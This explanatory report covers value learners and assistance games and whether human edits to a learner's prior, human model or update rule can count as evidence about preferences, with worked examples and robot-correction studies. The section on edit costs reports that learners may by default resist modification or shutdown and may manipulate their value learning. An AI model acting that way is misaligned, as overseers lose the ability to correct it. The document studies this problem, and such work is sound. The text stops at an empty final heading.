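# Reading human edits to a value learner as evidence about human preferences

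## What can people change in a machine that learns their preferences?

A value learner is a machine that starts out unsure what people want and infers it from what they do. Its designers give it a range of possible goals, each with a probability, and it updates those probabilities as it observes human behaviour. The idea is part of research on AI alignment, which studies how to get machines to pursue what people actually want, and it addresses the problem that people often write their wishes down wrongly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, repeatedly. A robot that treats its reward as uncertain and learns more about it by watching people has at least some way to correct such a mistake.

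The designers of a value learner can also make mistakes, including in how it learns. They may give the machine skewed starting probabilities, or make it give too little weight to people's choices. Someone who finds such a mistake may want to change the part of the machine that infers preferences. An edit is a deliberate change of this kind, as opposed to a correction of one action. Does an edit only change the machine, or is it also evidence about what people want?

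### The parts of a value learner

The learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions, which are rules that score outcomes or courses of action. It assumes that one of them matches what people want and has to infer which one. The prior is the probability it gives each candidate before it has any evidence. The human model is its assumption about how likely each human action is, given what the person wants. The learner can't learn anything from behaviour without this model. For example, a walk to the kitchen in the morning is evidence that someone wants coffee only if people who want coffee go there more often than people who don't.

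The update rule computes new probabilities from the old ones and a new observation. The usual rule is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each candidate's old probability by the probability of the observed action under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. To choose what to do, the learner scores each available action under every candidate, weights the scores by the current probabilities and takes the action with the highest total.

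Many designs assume that people choose well but imperfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a common version as "noisily expert". The probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value to the person, so good options are likely and bad ones remain possible. A single number, written β in many papers, sets how reliable the person is assumed to be. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a β near zero represents someone who picks at random, and a very large β represents someone who almost always picks the best option.

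### Where the idea comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward behind an agent's behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) showed how to combine prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The proposal that artificial agents in general should learn values goes back to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong summarises the proposal as leaving an agent partly unprogrammed at the start and having it learn values as it develops, somewhat as children do.

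Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this as a game with two players, a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though many later papers call it an "assistance game". At the start, a reward parameter θ is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. On each turn both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore gains by learning θ, and the human gains by helping it learn. The paper also proves that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's probabilities over θ, so the robot needs no other memory of the past.

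In one of their examples, θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person values paperclips relative to staples. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The robot has nothing left to learn by then, so it should act on its average estimate of θ. It should make 90 paperclips if the average is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. So a shift in the robot's probabilities changes what it does only if the shift moves the average past one of those thresholds.

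The human in this game can make paperclips but can't change the robot's prior. The rules of the game set the prior and the robot's assumptions about how people act, just as they set the number of staples the robot can produce. The game as defined doesn't cover someone resetting a number inside the robot.

Explicit value learners exist mainly in research. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible rewards. The paper's own game has more than 10^400 possible goals, but the goals are houses in the video game Minecraft. Developers mostly shape language models by further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as turning people's rankings of answers into one reward function, then adjusting the model to produce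 answers that score well. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with an assistance game, in which the machine keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and so has a reason to ask before acting.

### A learner with two hypotheses

The smallest interesting value learner has two hypotheses about what people want. Suppose a household robot can work fast or quietly. It assigns a prior of 0.9 to hypothesis A, that people want speed, and 0.1 to hypothesis B, that they want quiet. Its human model sets human reliability at 0.8, meaning that people pick what they really prefer 80% of the time. (In the exponential version, this corresponds to a β of about 1.39 if the preferred option is worth one point more than the other.) The robot scores one point if it works the way people want and zero otherwise, so it chooses whichever way is more likely to be right.

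Now someone switches the robot to quiet. Under B, a quiet choice has probability 0.8; under A it is a slip, with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives

P(B after a quiet choice) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The choice has tripled the probability of B, and the robot still works fast at the next opportunity, since A keeps 0.69.

Before the choice, the odds of B against A are 1 to 9. A quiet choice is four times as likely under B as under A (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 9. The robot switches only if the odds pass 1 to 1. A second quiet choice would raise them past that point to 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64 for B.

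An owner who doesn't want to wait for a second choice, or thinks one should have been enough, can change any of three parts of the robot. The owner can reset the prior to 0.5 and 0.5, on the grounds that nobody had a good reason to favour speed. The owner can also change the human model, raising the reliability from 0.8 to 0.95 so that one choice counts for more. Or the owner can change the update rule so that the robot counts each observation twice.

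| Learner | Starting odds, B to A | One quiet choice multiplies the odds by | B after a quiet choice | B after a quiet choice, then a fast one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1 to 9 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Prior set to 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reliability raised to 0.95 | 1 to 9 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Each observation counted twice | 1 to 9 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Each edit takes B past one half after the single quiet choice, so all three edited robots switch to quiet and look the same to anyone watching them work that day. The last column shows how they differ if the next person picks fast. The two choices then cancel, and B falls back to 0.10 in the robots with the edited human model and the edited update rule, as it does in the unedited robot. In the robot with the new prior, B ends at 0.50. Resetting the prior removes a standing bias towards speed, while the other two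 edits make the robot respond more strongly to whatever people do next, including choices in favour of speed.

The double-counting edit is also odd in a way the others aren't, because it gives one choice exactly the weight of two separate choices when only one took place. An owner might use it as a crude fix for a robot that learns too slowly, but it is harder to read as a claim about the world.

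### Why not simply wait for more evidence?

In the household example, waiting would be enough, because the unedited robot switches by itself after one more quiet choice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse a building game in which waiting can fail. The game has two candidate goals, each a Tetris shape. With two blocks already in place, the only good move toward one shape is to add a block at the side. For the other shape, an L, adding a block at the side or on top is equally good. Even a perfectly reliable person who wants the L would therefore place the side block half the time, so a side block can at most double the odds of the first shape. If the robot starts with a probability of more than two thirds on the L and the person wants the other shape, the robot finishes the L no matter what the person does.

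Raising the reliability would not help, because the calculation already allows for perfect reliability. Resetting the prior to even odds would work, because one side block would then give the first shape a probability of two thirds. The paper's remedy is for the designers to replace the learner's model of the human with one in which people choose moves partly to inform the robot. A side block is then much stronger evidence of the goal than it would be from someone working alone. In the class of games the paper studies, this change lets the robot identify the goal in a single step.

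### What an edit costs by the learner's own figures

All three edits look like losses according to the learner's probabilities before the edit. After the quiet choice, the unedited robot assigns A a probability of 0.69, so its expected score is 0.69 points for working fast and 0.31 for working quietly. An edit that makes it work quietly therefore lowers the expected score by 0.38 points.

An edit looks no better if the owner proposes it before anyone has chosen anything. The unedited robot will then work fast whatever the first choice is, and its prior gives this a 90% chance of being right. Each of the three edited robots would do whatever the person picks, and under the robot's human model, people pick what they want 80% of the time. By the robot's estimate, all three edits therefore lower its chance of being right from 90% to 80%.

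This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A learner already picks the action that scores best by its current probabilities, so an edit that changes the action can't improve the expected score by those same probabilities, and an edit that changes no action is worth nothing. The owner may be entirely right that 0.9 was a silly prior. The calculation has no place for that thought, because it uses the silly prior to judge the replacement. (A separate worry is that a learner stops deferring to people once it has learned all it can from them, but here the conflict starts after a single choice.)

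Even if the robot scores the edit poorly, whether it resists depends on what it can do and what it would lose by resisting. Still, the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says that agents may by default resist shutdown and modification, and Armstrong argues that an agent that follows its current values while still learning its later ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't reliably remove the problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes value learners that lose their incentive to follow a shutdown instruction because the programmers made an error in the set of possible rewards. This is a problem because errors in the model are the main reason anyone would want to edit it.

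### The proposal

The calculation above doesn't account for the fact that a person made the edit, presumably for a reason. Owners who want speed don't often edit a fast robot to make it quieter. If that is true, the edit is evidence for B, and a learner that ignores it discards information about the owner's preferences.

The proposal is for the learner to treat the edit as another observation of people. It would estimate how likely the edit is if people want speed and how likely it is if they want quiet, then update by Bayes' rule, as it did for the quiet choice. If the edit is sufficiently more likely under B, the learner's probability of B rises above one half. The unedited learner would then choose to work quietly anyway, so it no longer loses anything by switching to quiet.

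The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes how an agent in the CIRL framework interprets a human switching it off as evidence that being off has the higher reward. To interpret edits the same way, the agent also needs an intervention model, which gives the probability that people will make a particular edit or correction, given what they want. The 80% figure in the example isn't enough on its own because it covers choices between fast and quiet, not how often people reset priors.

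Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant sometimes builds a wall too tall. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant infers the right height and breaks the rest. Some robots similarly treat a push on the arm as a sign of what the person wants. In both of these ordinary corrections, the person changes an action and leaves the prior, the human model and the update rule as the designers installed them.

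## How do robots learn an objective from being pushed?

Roboticists most often handle a push on a robot arm with impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring centred on its planned path. The arm gives way under a person's hand, which keeps people safe, and returns to the plan when they let go. Other controllers stop the arm, let it go limp or change its timing, but they too treat the push as a disturbance and resume the original plan afterwards.

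*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. Someone who worries that the mug will fall and break pushes the arm down. Under impedance control, the arm rises again as soon as they let go, so they have to keep pushing for the rest of the trip. The paper argues that people push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong. A robot with the right objective would not have needed the push, so the push is evidence about what the objective should be.

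### From a push to a new objective

The robot scores paths by their features, which are measurable aspects of the task such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight, and the list of weights, θ, is the objective. As in the assistance game, only the person knows θ. The reward also includes a penalty for the person's effort, since ideally the person wouldn't have to push.

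Bajcsy and colleagues model the human with the exponential form from the previous section: the better a push makes the rest of the task according to θ, the more probable it is. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version of this work, explains in the same terms that treating pushes as random disturbances means assuming that every push is equally likely whatever the person wants. By Bayes' rule, such a push can't change the probability of any θ. Absorbing a push and learning from it therefore differ only in the assumption about why people push.

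An exact solution would take far too long for an arm that must respond while someone is holding it. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore keep a single best estimate of the weights, written θ̂, in place of a full probability distribution. They also compare whole paths, which is easier than working out the value of a momentary force. When someone pushes, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It takes its planned path, ξ_R, which is the path with the best score under the current weights.
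2. It bends that path in the direction of the push. The current point moves most, its neighbours move less, and the start and end stay put. The bent path, ξ_H, is the robot's estimate of what the person would have preferred.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths, which gives the totals Φ(ξ_R) and Φ(ξ_H).
4. It shifts the weights in proportion to the difference between the totals.
5. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

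The second step supplies what researchers call the grounding of the signal, a mapping from the push to the robot behaviour it would bring about. The fourth step uses this formula, where t counts time steps and α sets the size of the shift:

θ̂ᵗ⁺¹ = θ̂ᵗ + α (Φ(ξ_Hᵗ) − Φ(ξ_Rᵗ))

Suppose a planned path has five points, and the robot measures closeness to the table on a scale from 0 to 1. The mug stays high until the end, so the points score 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, for a total of 1.6. The person pushes down at the third point. This raises that point's score by 0.4 and its two neighbours' scores by 0.2 each, so the bent path's total is 0.8 higher, at 2.4. If α is 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, say from 0.1 to 0.5. The new plan keeps the mug lower from then on. Because the robot has changed a weight and not just a path, it would also carry the mug lower over a second table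 that nobody has pushed it towards.

α is the robot's learning rate, and in the derivation it is also the variance of the robot's prior, a bell-shaped distribution centred on its starting weights. A large α means the designers think the true weights may lie far from the starting ones. Anyone who raises α to make the robot learn faster also widens its prior, perhaps without noticing.

A robot that keeps a single estimate does somewhat worse than one that tracks probabilities. Losey and colleagues simulated a robot that had two hypotheses and gave the correct one a prior of only 0.1, much like the household robot that favoured speed. They compared tracking full probabilities with using the formula above by measuring regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right objective. When the simulated person behaved as the human model assumes, normalised regret was 0.55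 with full probabilities and 0.62 with the formula. The gap is small, though the researchers had chosen α so that the first update would match in the two versions.

### What happened when people pushed

To test the method, Bajcsy and colleagues recruited ten people at the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed robot arm carried a cup while following the wrong objective. It tilted the cup in one task, held it too high in another, and carried it over a laptop in a third. Participants tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with the same robot under plain impedance control.

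When the robot learned from their pushes, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's path came closer to the desired one. Participants rated whether the robot understood them on a seven-point scale, and the learning robot averaged 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the robot that didn't learn. They also found the learning robot more collaborative, but no more predictable. One participant commented that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode".

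These are large effects for such a small group, but the tasks were easy because each had only one unknown weight. A push could change that weight too much or too little, but it could never change the wrong one. The researchers also chose the objective and showed participants the desired path beforehand, so the study tests whether a robot can recover a stated objective from pushes. People who are still working out what they want might push quite differently.

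### Pushes that change the wrong weight

When several weights are unknown, a clumsy push can teach the robot something the person didn't mean. Suppose that in the mug example the robot also has a feature for distance from the person, with a weight of 0.6. While pushing down, the person accidentally drags the mug towards themselves, and the total for this feature falls by 0.2. The formula then lowers the feature's weight by 0.1, to 0.5. The robot now gives less weight to keeping its distance, and the person may have to push again to undo that.

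Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They address it by updating only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example, closeness to the table changed by 0.8 and distance from the person by 0.2, so the robot updates only the weight for closeness to the table. This rule assumes that people mean to correct one aspect of the task at a time, though that aspect may change from one moment to the next.

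In simulation, the one-feature rule made no difference when the person pushed perfectly. It helped when the simulated person tended to pull the cup towards their body while correcting its height. That person had to correct the original robot at 5.24 time steps on average, but had to correct the robot with the rule at only 3.56.

A second user study, with twelve people, gave mixed results. In one task only the weight for the cup's height above the table was wrong, and in the other the weight for the cup's angle was wrong too. When both were wrong, the one-feature rule led to significantly better final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, the rule protected the cup's angle better but did significantly worse on the height, which people were trying to correct. In both tasks the rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot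 had learned, but they did not push for less time or with less force.

Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is more useful when people have several things to teach. Still, the result for the simpler task is awkward, because that task best fits the assumption that people intend one correction at a time.

### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

Choosing one feature from a list can't help if the right feature isn't on the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table, and her push also brings the arm nearer the table. The robot therefore learns to move closer to the table, which she didn't intend.

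The robot's model is misspecified, meaning that none of the objectives it can represent is the true one. A full probability distribution over objectives doesn't fix this, because Bayes' rule only compares the available hypotheses with one another. Even if a push is very unlikely under all of them, one can become much more probable because the push is less unlikely under it than under the others.

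Suppose a robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the person wants the cup low and that the person wants it away from a laptop. It considers three possible pushes: down, away from the laptop, and a twist that sets the cup upright. Pushing down is worth one point under the first hypothesis, and pushing away from the laptop is worth one point under the second. The twist also lowers the cup slightly, so it is worth 0.3 points under the first. All other combinations of push and hypothesis are worth nothing. The robot sets β at 5, which describes a fairly reliable person.

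Now someone who wants the cup upright twists it. In the robot's model, this push has a probability of 0.029 if the person wants the cup low and 0.007 if they want it away from the laptop. Both figures are tiny, but the first is more than four times the second, so the robot's probability that the person wants the cup low rises from 0.50 to 0.81.

The remedy of Bobu and colleagues is to stop treating β as a fixed number. The general version appears in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot keeps a joint belief, meaning a probability for each combination of objective and β, and updates all of them by Bayes' rule:

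b′(θ, β) ∝ P(push | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Suppose β in the example is either 5 or 0, with equal probability at the start. Someone with a β of 0 pushes at random, so each push has a probability of one third whatever they want. Random pushing explains the twist much better than either objective does at a β of 5, so most of the probability moves to a β of 0, where the push carries no information about the objective.

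| Push | Probability that the person wants the cup low, β fixed at 5 | The same, β inferred | Probability that β is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Straight down | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Twist | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The robot now learns almost nothing about height from the twist. In this small example, it also learns less from a good push down, because it can't yet rule out that the person pushes at random. More good pushes would let it rule that out.

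β can be low even when the person isn't careless. The person in the example has a clear aim and carries it out well, but the robot can't represent that aim, so the push looks random under its model. Bobu and colleagues therefore call β "situational confidence" and read it as a measure of how well the robot's hypotheses explain what the person is doing.

### Estimating confidence while the arm is moving

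The joint belief takes too long to compute during a push, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort. The robot works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change in its known features. If the real push was close to that minimum, the person was probably trying to change those features. If a much smaller push would have done, they were probably after something else. The estimate is

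β̂ = k / (2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Take k = 7 and λ = 1. If the actual push has a squared size of 10 and the smallest sufficient one 9, the estimate is 3.5. If 2 would have been enough, it falls to 0.44.

The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its features can explain the push, using earlier pushes for which the researchers knew whether they could. It then shrinks the usual update as that probability falls, from nearly the full update for a well-explained push to almost none for a badly explained one.

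The researchers collected the earlier pushes from twelve people who were each told which feature to correct. They then ran the same recordings through robots with different feature lists, so that one robot's features could explain a push that another's could not. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's list included the feature being corrected. Even when the list lacked that feature, the pushes noticeably changed the other features, so a robot using the original formula would have learned from them.

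Another twelve people then took part in a live test, which both papers report. The arm held a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it lacked the feature that people were trying to correct. The test compared a robot that estimated its confidence with one that used the original formula, which in effect assumes that every push can be explained. When the feature was missing, the robot with estimated confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and its weights changed less along the way. Participants also reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly, although twelve people are too few to rule out a modest disadvantage from estimating confidence.

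The method limits damage but doesn't teach the robot what it was missing. If someone keeps setting the cup upright, the robot no longer draws silly conclusions about the table, but it doesn't learn to hold the cup upright either. This is uncomfortable because the pushes the method discounts are the ones that best show what the designers left out. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when the robot has low confidence in all its current hypotheses, it could instead ask for clarification or switch to a richer set.

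### When a missing feature looks like noise

The main weakness, which Bobu and colleagues describe themselves, is that a robot that lacks the right objective can still explain the person's behaviour fairly well with a wrong one. It then mistakes misspecification for a little noise.

This happened in one of their case studies, where people demonstrated the task by guiding the arm through the whole movement. Participants tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, the table and a laptop, but none for people. From one starting position, some participants also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one such demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid it. When other participants guided the arm straight past the laptop, the robot had low confidence in all of its hypotheses. Its confidence was still low when the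 researchers combined all twelve demonstrations, though it rated the laptop hypothesis slightly above the others.

A richer set of hypotheses makes the problem harder, because some wrong hypothesis will usually fit any single input. The robot then needs many varied inputs to discover that no single hypothesis explains them all.

The robot also made the opposite mistake, treating demonstrations as noisy even though it could represent what people wanted. It had a feature for closeness to the table, and by its formula the best path drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed natural to them, so the robot needed several demonstrations to identify the right objective clearly.

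In that case, the formula doesn't match how people actually move. The 2020 paper acknowledges that its method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong human model, since either can produce a low β. Someone repairing the robot would need to know which problem it has in order to choose between adding a feature and changing the model of how people act.

### Later work on corrections

The original formula also assumes that, given the objective, each push is independent of the others. But people often use several pushes to make one correction, and a later push may compensate for an earlier one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the approach to account for the connections between pushes.

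More recent research looks for evidence beyond the push itself. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the timing of people's corrections as a clue to their goal. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses changes in the robot's surroundings, so "edit" there does not mean a change to the learner. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines how a robot's skill and the readability of its movements affect the corrections people give.

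Some robots now also ask for the information they lack. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares several demonstrations of a task. People were probably controlling a feature deliberately if it barely varies between demonstrations, but its importance is probably still unclear if it varies widely. The robot says in plain language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the reward significantly better than random questions or passive data collection. It helps with features that people have taught badly, which is a different problem from features the robot doesn't have.

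### What nobody could correct by pushing

Participants in the user studies could push the robot to change its weights, and through them its path, but they couldn't add a feature to its list. The designers supplied the features for each task, which Bajcsy and colleagues state as an assumption. Participants also couldn't correct the robot's human model by pushing. If people don't choose pushes in the way the exponential formula assumes, more pushes only give the robot more data to misinterpret. Participants couldn't change the learning rule either, including the size of its steps and the way it bends a path.

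Estimating β lets the robot base a small part of its human model, its assumption about how reliable people are, on what they do. The exponential form is still fixed, and so is the calibration that turns an estimate of β into a decision about how much to learn.

The researchers, on the other hand, changed these parts repeatedly. When clumsy pushes taught the robot things people hadn't intended, Losey and colleagues restricted the update to one feature. When people corrected things the robot couldn't represent, Bobu and colleagues made β variable. Both changes were edits in this report's sense, and both responded to a mismatch between what people wanted and what the robot learned. The robots ran the new code but didn't use the change itself as evidence about what anyone wanted.

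## How could an edit to the learner be read the same way?

A robot can learn from a push because its designers have specified what else the person could have done and how each possible push would change the robot's path. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that these two kinds of information are enough to interpret many other human signals, including demonstrations, spoken instructions and pressing the off switch. They treat each signal as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options.

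### One recipe for many signals

Call the set of options C. The grounding, ψ, turns each option into a path for the robot, because a reward function can score a path but can't score a shove or a sentence. For a candidate reward function r, the probability that the person picks option c* is

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where the sum covers every option c in C. This is the exponential form again, with β for reliability. Jeon and colleagues derive it from the assumption that people settle for good enough, so that their choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the exponential is the one that builds in no further assumptions. The larger the shortfall, the smaller the β.

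For a push, the options are the displacements the person could have given the arm, and the grounding is the bent path from the previous section. Suppose a robot carrying a mug considers three options for the person: a push down, no push and a push up. The resulting paths are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to someone who wants the mug low, and 0, 1 and 2 to someone who wants it high. With β = 1, the probability of a push down is e² / (e² + e + 1) ≈ 0.67 if the person wants the mug low and 0.09 if they want it high. A push down therefore multiplies the odds that the person wants the mug low by about 7.4.

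The off switch gives people only two options. If they do nothing, the robot follows its planned path. If they press the switch, the robot follows the same path up to that moment and then stands still. Suppose a cleaning robot is about to drive over a rug. Going on is worth 1 point if people want the rug cleaned and −1 if they want it left alone, while standing still is worth 0. With β at 1, the probability of a press is 0.73 if people want the rug left alone and 0.27 if they want it cleaned. If the robot starts with even odds and someone presses the switch, its probability that people want the rug left alone rises to 0.73. Doing nothing is also a choice, so if nobody presses the switch, that probability falls to 0.27.

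The interpretation of a signal depends as much on the alternatives the person had as on the signal itself. In one of the paper's examples, someone tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves would obey, but a person who wanted it to stay put would have told it to. The formula accounts for this because it includes "stay put" among the instructions the person could have given.

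Researchers still use the recipe. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models human feedback this way, including the off switch, which it maps to a halted path. The evidence that a machine gains from combining many kinds of feedback is weaker. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments and found that each could train a useful reward model. Averaging the six models matched the best single kind in one simulated running task, but in another it did no better than the average single kind. All the feedback came from software, so the study can't show how well the formula describes people.

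### Applying the recipe to an edit

Jeon and colleagues don't include edits to the learner among their types of feedback. The rest of this subsection is derived from their formula and isn't one of their results.

The options are to make one of the possible edits or to leave the learner alone. The natural grounding for each option is what the resulting learner would do. For example, after one quiet choice, the household robot assigns probability 0.31 to hypothesis B, that people want quiet, and still works fast. The owner then makes an edit that would switch it to quiet. For simplicity, we assume that the owner's only alternative was to leave the robot alone, and we consider only the next job.

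If people are as reliable with edits as they are with ordinary choices, the edit has a probability of 0.8 under B and 0.2 under hypothesis A, that people want speed. The edit therefore multiplies the odds of B by 4, from 4:9 to 16:9, which raises the probability of B from 0.31 to 0.64. The unedited robot's own calculation would now lead it to work quietly.

The result depends heavily on the reliability figure:

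| Assumed reliability of edits | The edit multiplies the odds of B by | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.31 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 69% | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.89 |

Below about 69%, B stays under one half, and the robot would still choose to work fast. People may be better or worse at editing than at ordinary choices. An edit is usually more deliberate than flicking a switch, but the editor has to predict how the learner will behave afterwards. Reliability differs between ordinary kinds of feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work in which demonstrations are more informative than comparisons if people are highly reliable, but comparisons are the better choice if people are less reliable. A learner that reads edits would need a separate reliability figure for them, which it can't get by watching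 people choose between fast and quiet.

The timing of the edit matters too. Suppose the owner makes the same edit before anyone has chosen anything, so that the robot follows the next person's choice instead of working fast regardless. The edit then has a probability of 0.75 under B and 0.43 under A, so it multiplies the odds of B by only 1.7 and raises B's probability from 0.10 to 0.16. An owner who wants speed loses little by making this edit, so it is only weak evidence that the owner doesn't want speed.

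### Three edits with one meaning

The factor of 4 is exactly what a second quiet choice would have contributed. This simplifies the calculation, but it means the robot has treated an edit to its learner as another choice of quiet work. Resetting the prior, raising the reliability and counting each observation twice all lead to quiet work on the next job, so the formula gives the three edits the same probability. The robot therefore learns that the owner probably wants quiet, but not which part of the learner the owner thought was broken.

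Comparing the robots' later behaviour may not distinguish them. The robot with the higher reliability and the one that counts observations twice both work quietly whenever people have chosen quiet more often than fast, and otherwise work fast. The robot with the reset prior follows the same rule, except that it is undecided when the two counts are equal. If it breaks ties in favour of speed, all three robots will always behave identically.

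The three robots can act differently when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a baby is asleep, so that working fast when people want quiet is three times as bad as the opposite mistake. The robot should then work quietly if B has a probability above one quarter. After one quiet choice and one fast one, the robot with the reset prior assigns 0.50 to B and works quietly, while the other two assign 0.10 and work fast. Those two are harder to tell apart. After a single quiet choice, they act differently only if the robot needs odds for B between 16 to 9 and 19 to 9 to work quietly.

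Even a grounding that separated the edits perfectly would not be enough, because the robot's only hypotheses are that people want speed and that they want quiet. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of "the prior was wrong" if that isn't among the hypotheses. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a "meta-level" category for feedback that can't be translated directly into a reward signal but helps a machine interpret other feedback. Raising the robot's reliability figure seems to be an example, since the owner is telling the robot how much weight to give people's choices. The recipe can use such a message only through the behaviour it leads to.

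Similar edits also distort the arithmetic. Suppose the robot lists all three edits as separate options alongside leaving it alone. Because the three split the probability of an edit between them, each has a probability of 4/13 under B and 1/7 under A. Seeing any one of them now multiplies the odds of B by only about 2.15, which raises the probability of B to only 0.49. The robot would keep working fast just because its designers listed three ways of doing the same thing.

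This is a known fault of the exponential formula. *LESS is More* (2020) illustrates it with a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. With one path on each side, the formula gives each a probability of one half. Adding two more paths on the right to the model, nearly identical to the first, lowers the probability of going left to one quarter, although nothing about the person has changed. The paper proposes a model that corrects for similarity between options. This correction could restore the factor of 4 here if it treated the three edits as a single option, but it would not show the robot which of them the owner had a reason to prefer.

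### Reading the kind of signal people chose

When a robot receives several signals, the simplest approach is to multiply their probabilities, as the calculation above did with the quiet choice and the edit. This treats the signals as independent once the reward is known. Jeon and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when people can choose between kinds of signal. Someone who turns a robot off when they could have corrected it also reveals that they thought stopping was better than any available correction.

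They call this selection between kinds of feedback "meta-choice" and model it with the same exponential formula, applied in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback and then a particular signal of that kind. The probability of picking kind i is

P(i | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the average reward of the paths the person would bring about by using kind i, and the sum covers every kind j. The new coefficient β₀ measures how well people choose between kinds. It is separate from the β for each kind, so the model can describe someone who knows that a correction is called for but struggles to move a heavy arm.

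The researchers tested the idea in a small simulated world in which a robot has to reach a goal without crossing lava. The simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was best. A robot that considered the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the off signal. In another layout, a correction was best, and the robot learned that reaching the goal was important because the person hadn't switched it off. Accounting for meta-choice made no difference when the person picked the kind of feedback at random, but it reduced regret more as β₀ increased.

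Meta-choice could also help with edits. Suppose the household robot has ten jobs left and a switch that sets only the next one. An owner who flicks the switch gets one quiet job and nine fast ones, and an owner who edits the robot gets ten quiet ones. The robot can't distinguish these choices if it looks only at the next job, but it can if it scores each option by the share of all ten jobs that go the way the owner wants. The switch scores 1 for an owner who wants quiet just this once and 0.1 for one who wants it permanently, and the edit scores the reverse. With β₀ at 1.39, an edit multiplies the odds of a permanent wish by about 3.5. The same reasoning could help the robot work out which part of it the owner thought was broken, if different kinds of edit give the owner different results and the robot has hypotheses about what is wrong with it.

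But the method can do harm if people don't choose the kind of feedback deliberately. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot with the wrong β₀ and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. The errors were small as long as the simulated person chose with at least moderate care. When the person picked at random but the robot assumed a deliberate choice, its beliefs ended up far from the correct ones and its expected regret was high. The researchers advise dropping the assumption of deliberate choice if people seem poor at choosing between kinds of feedback. This is a concern for edits, since an owner may well reset the prior only because it was the first setting they found.

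### Reading a designer's reward as evidence

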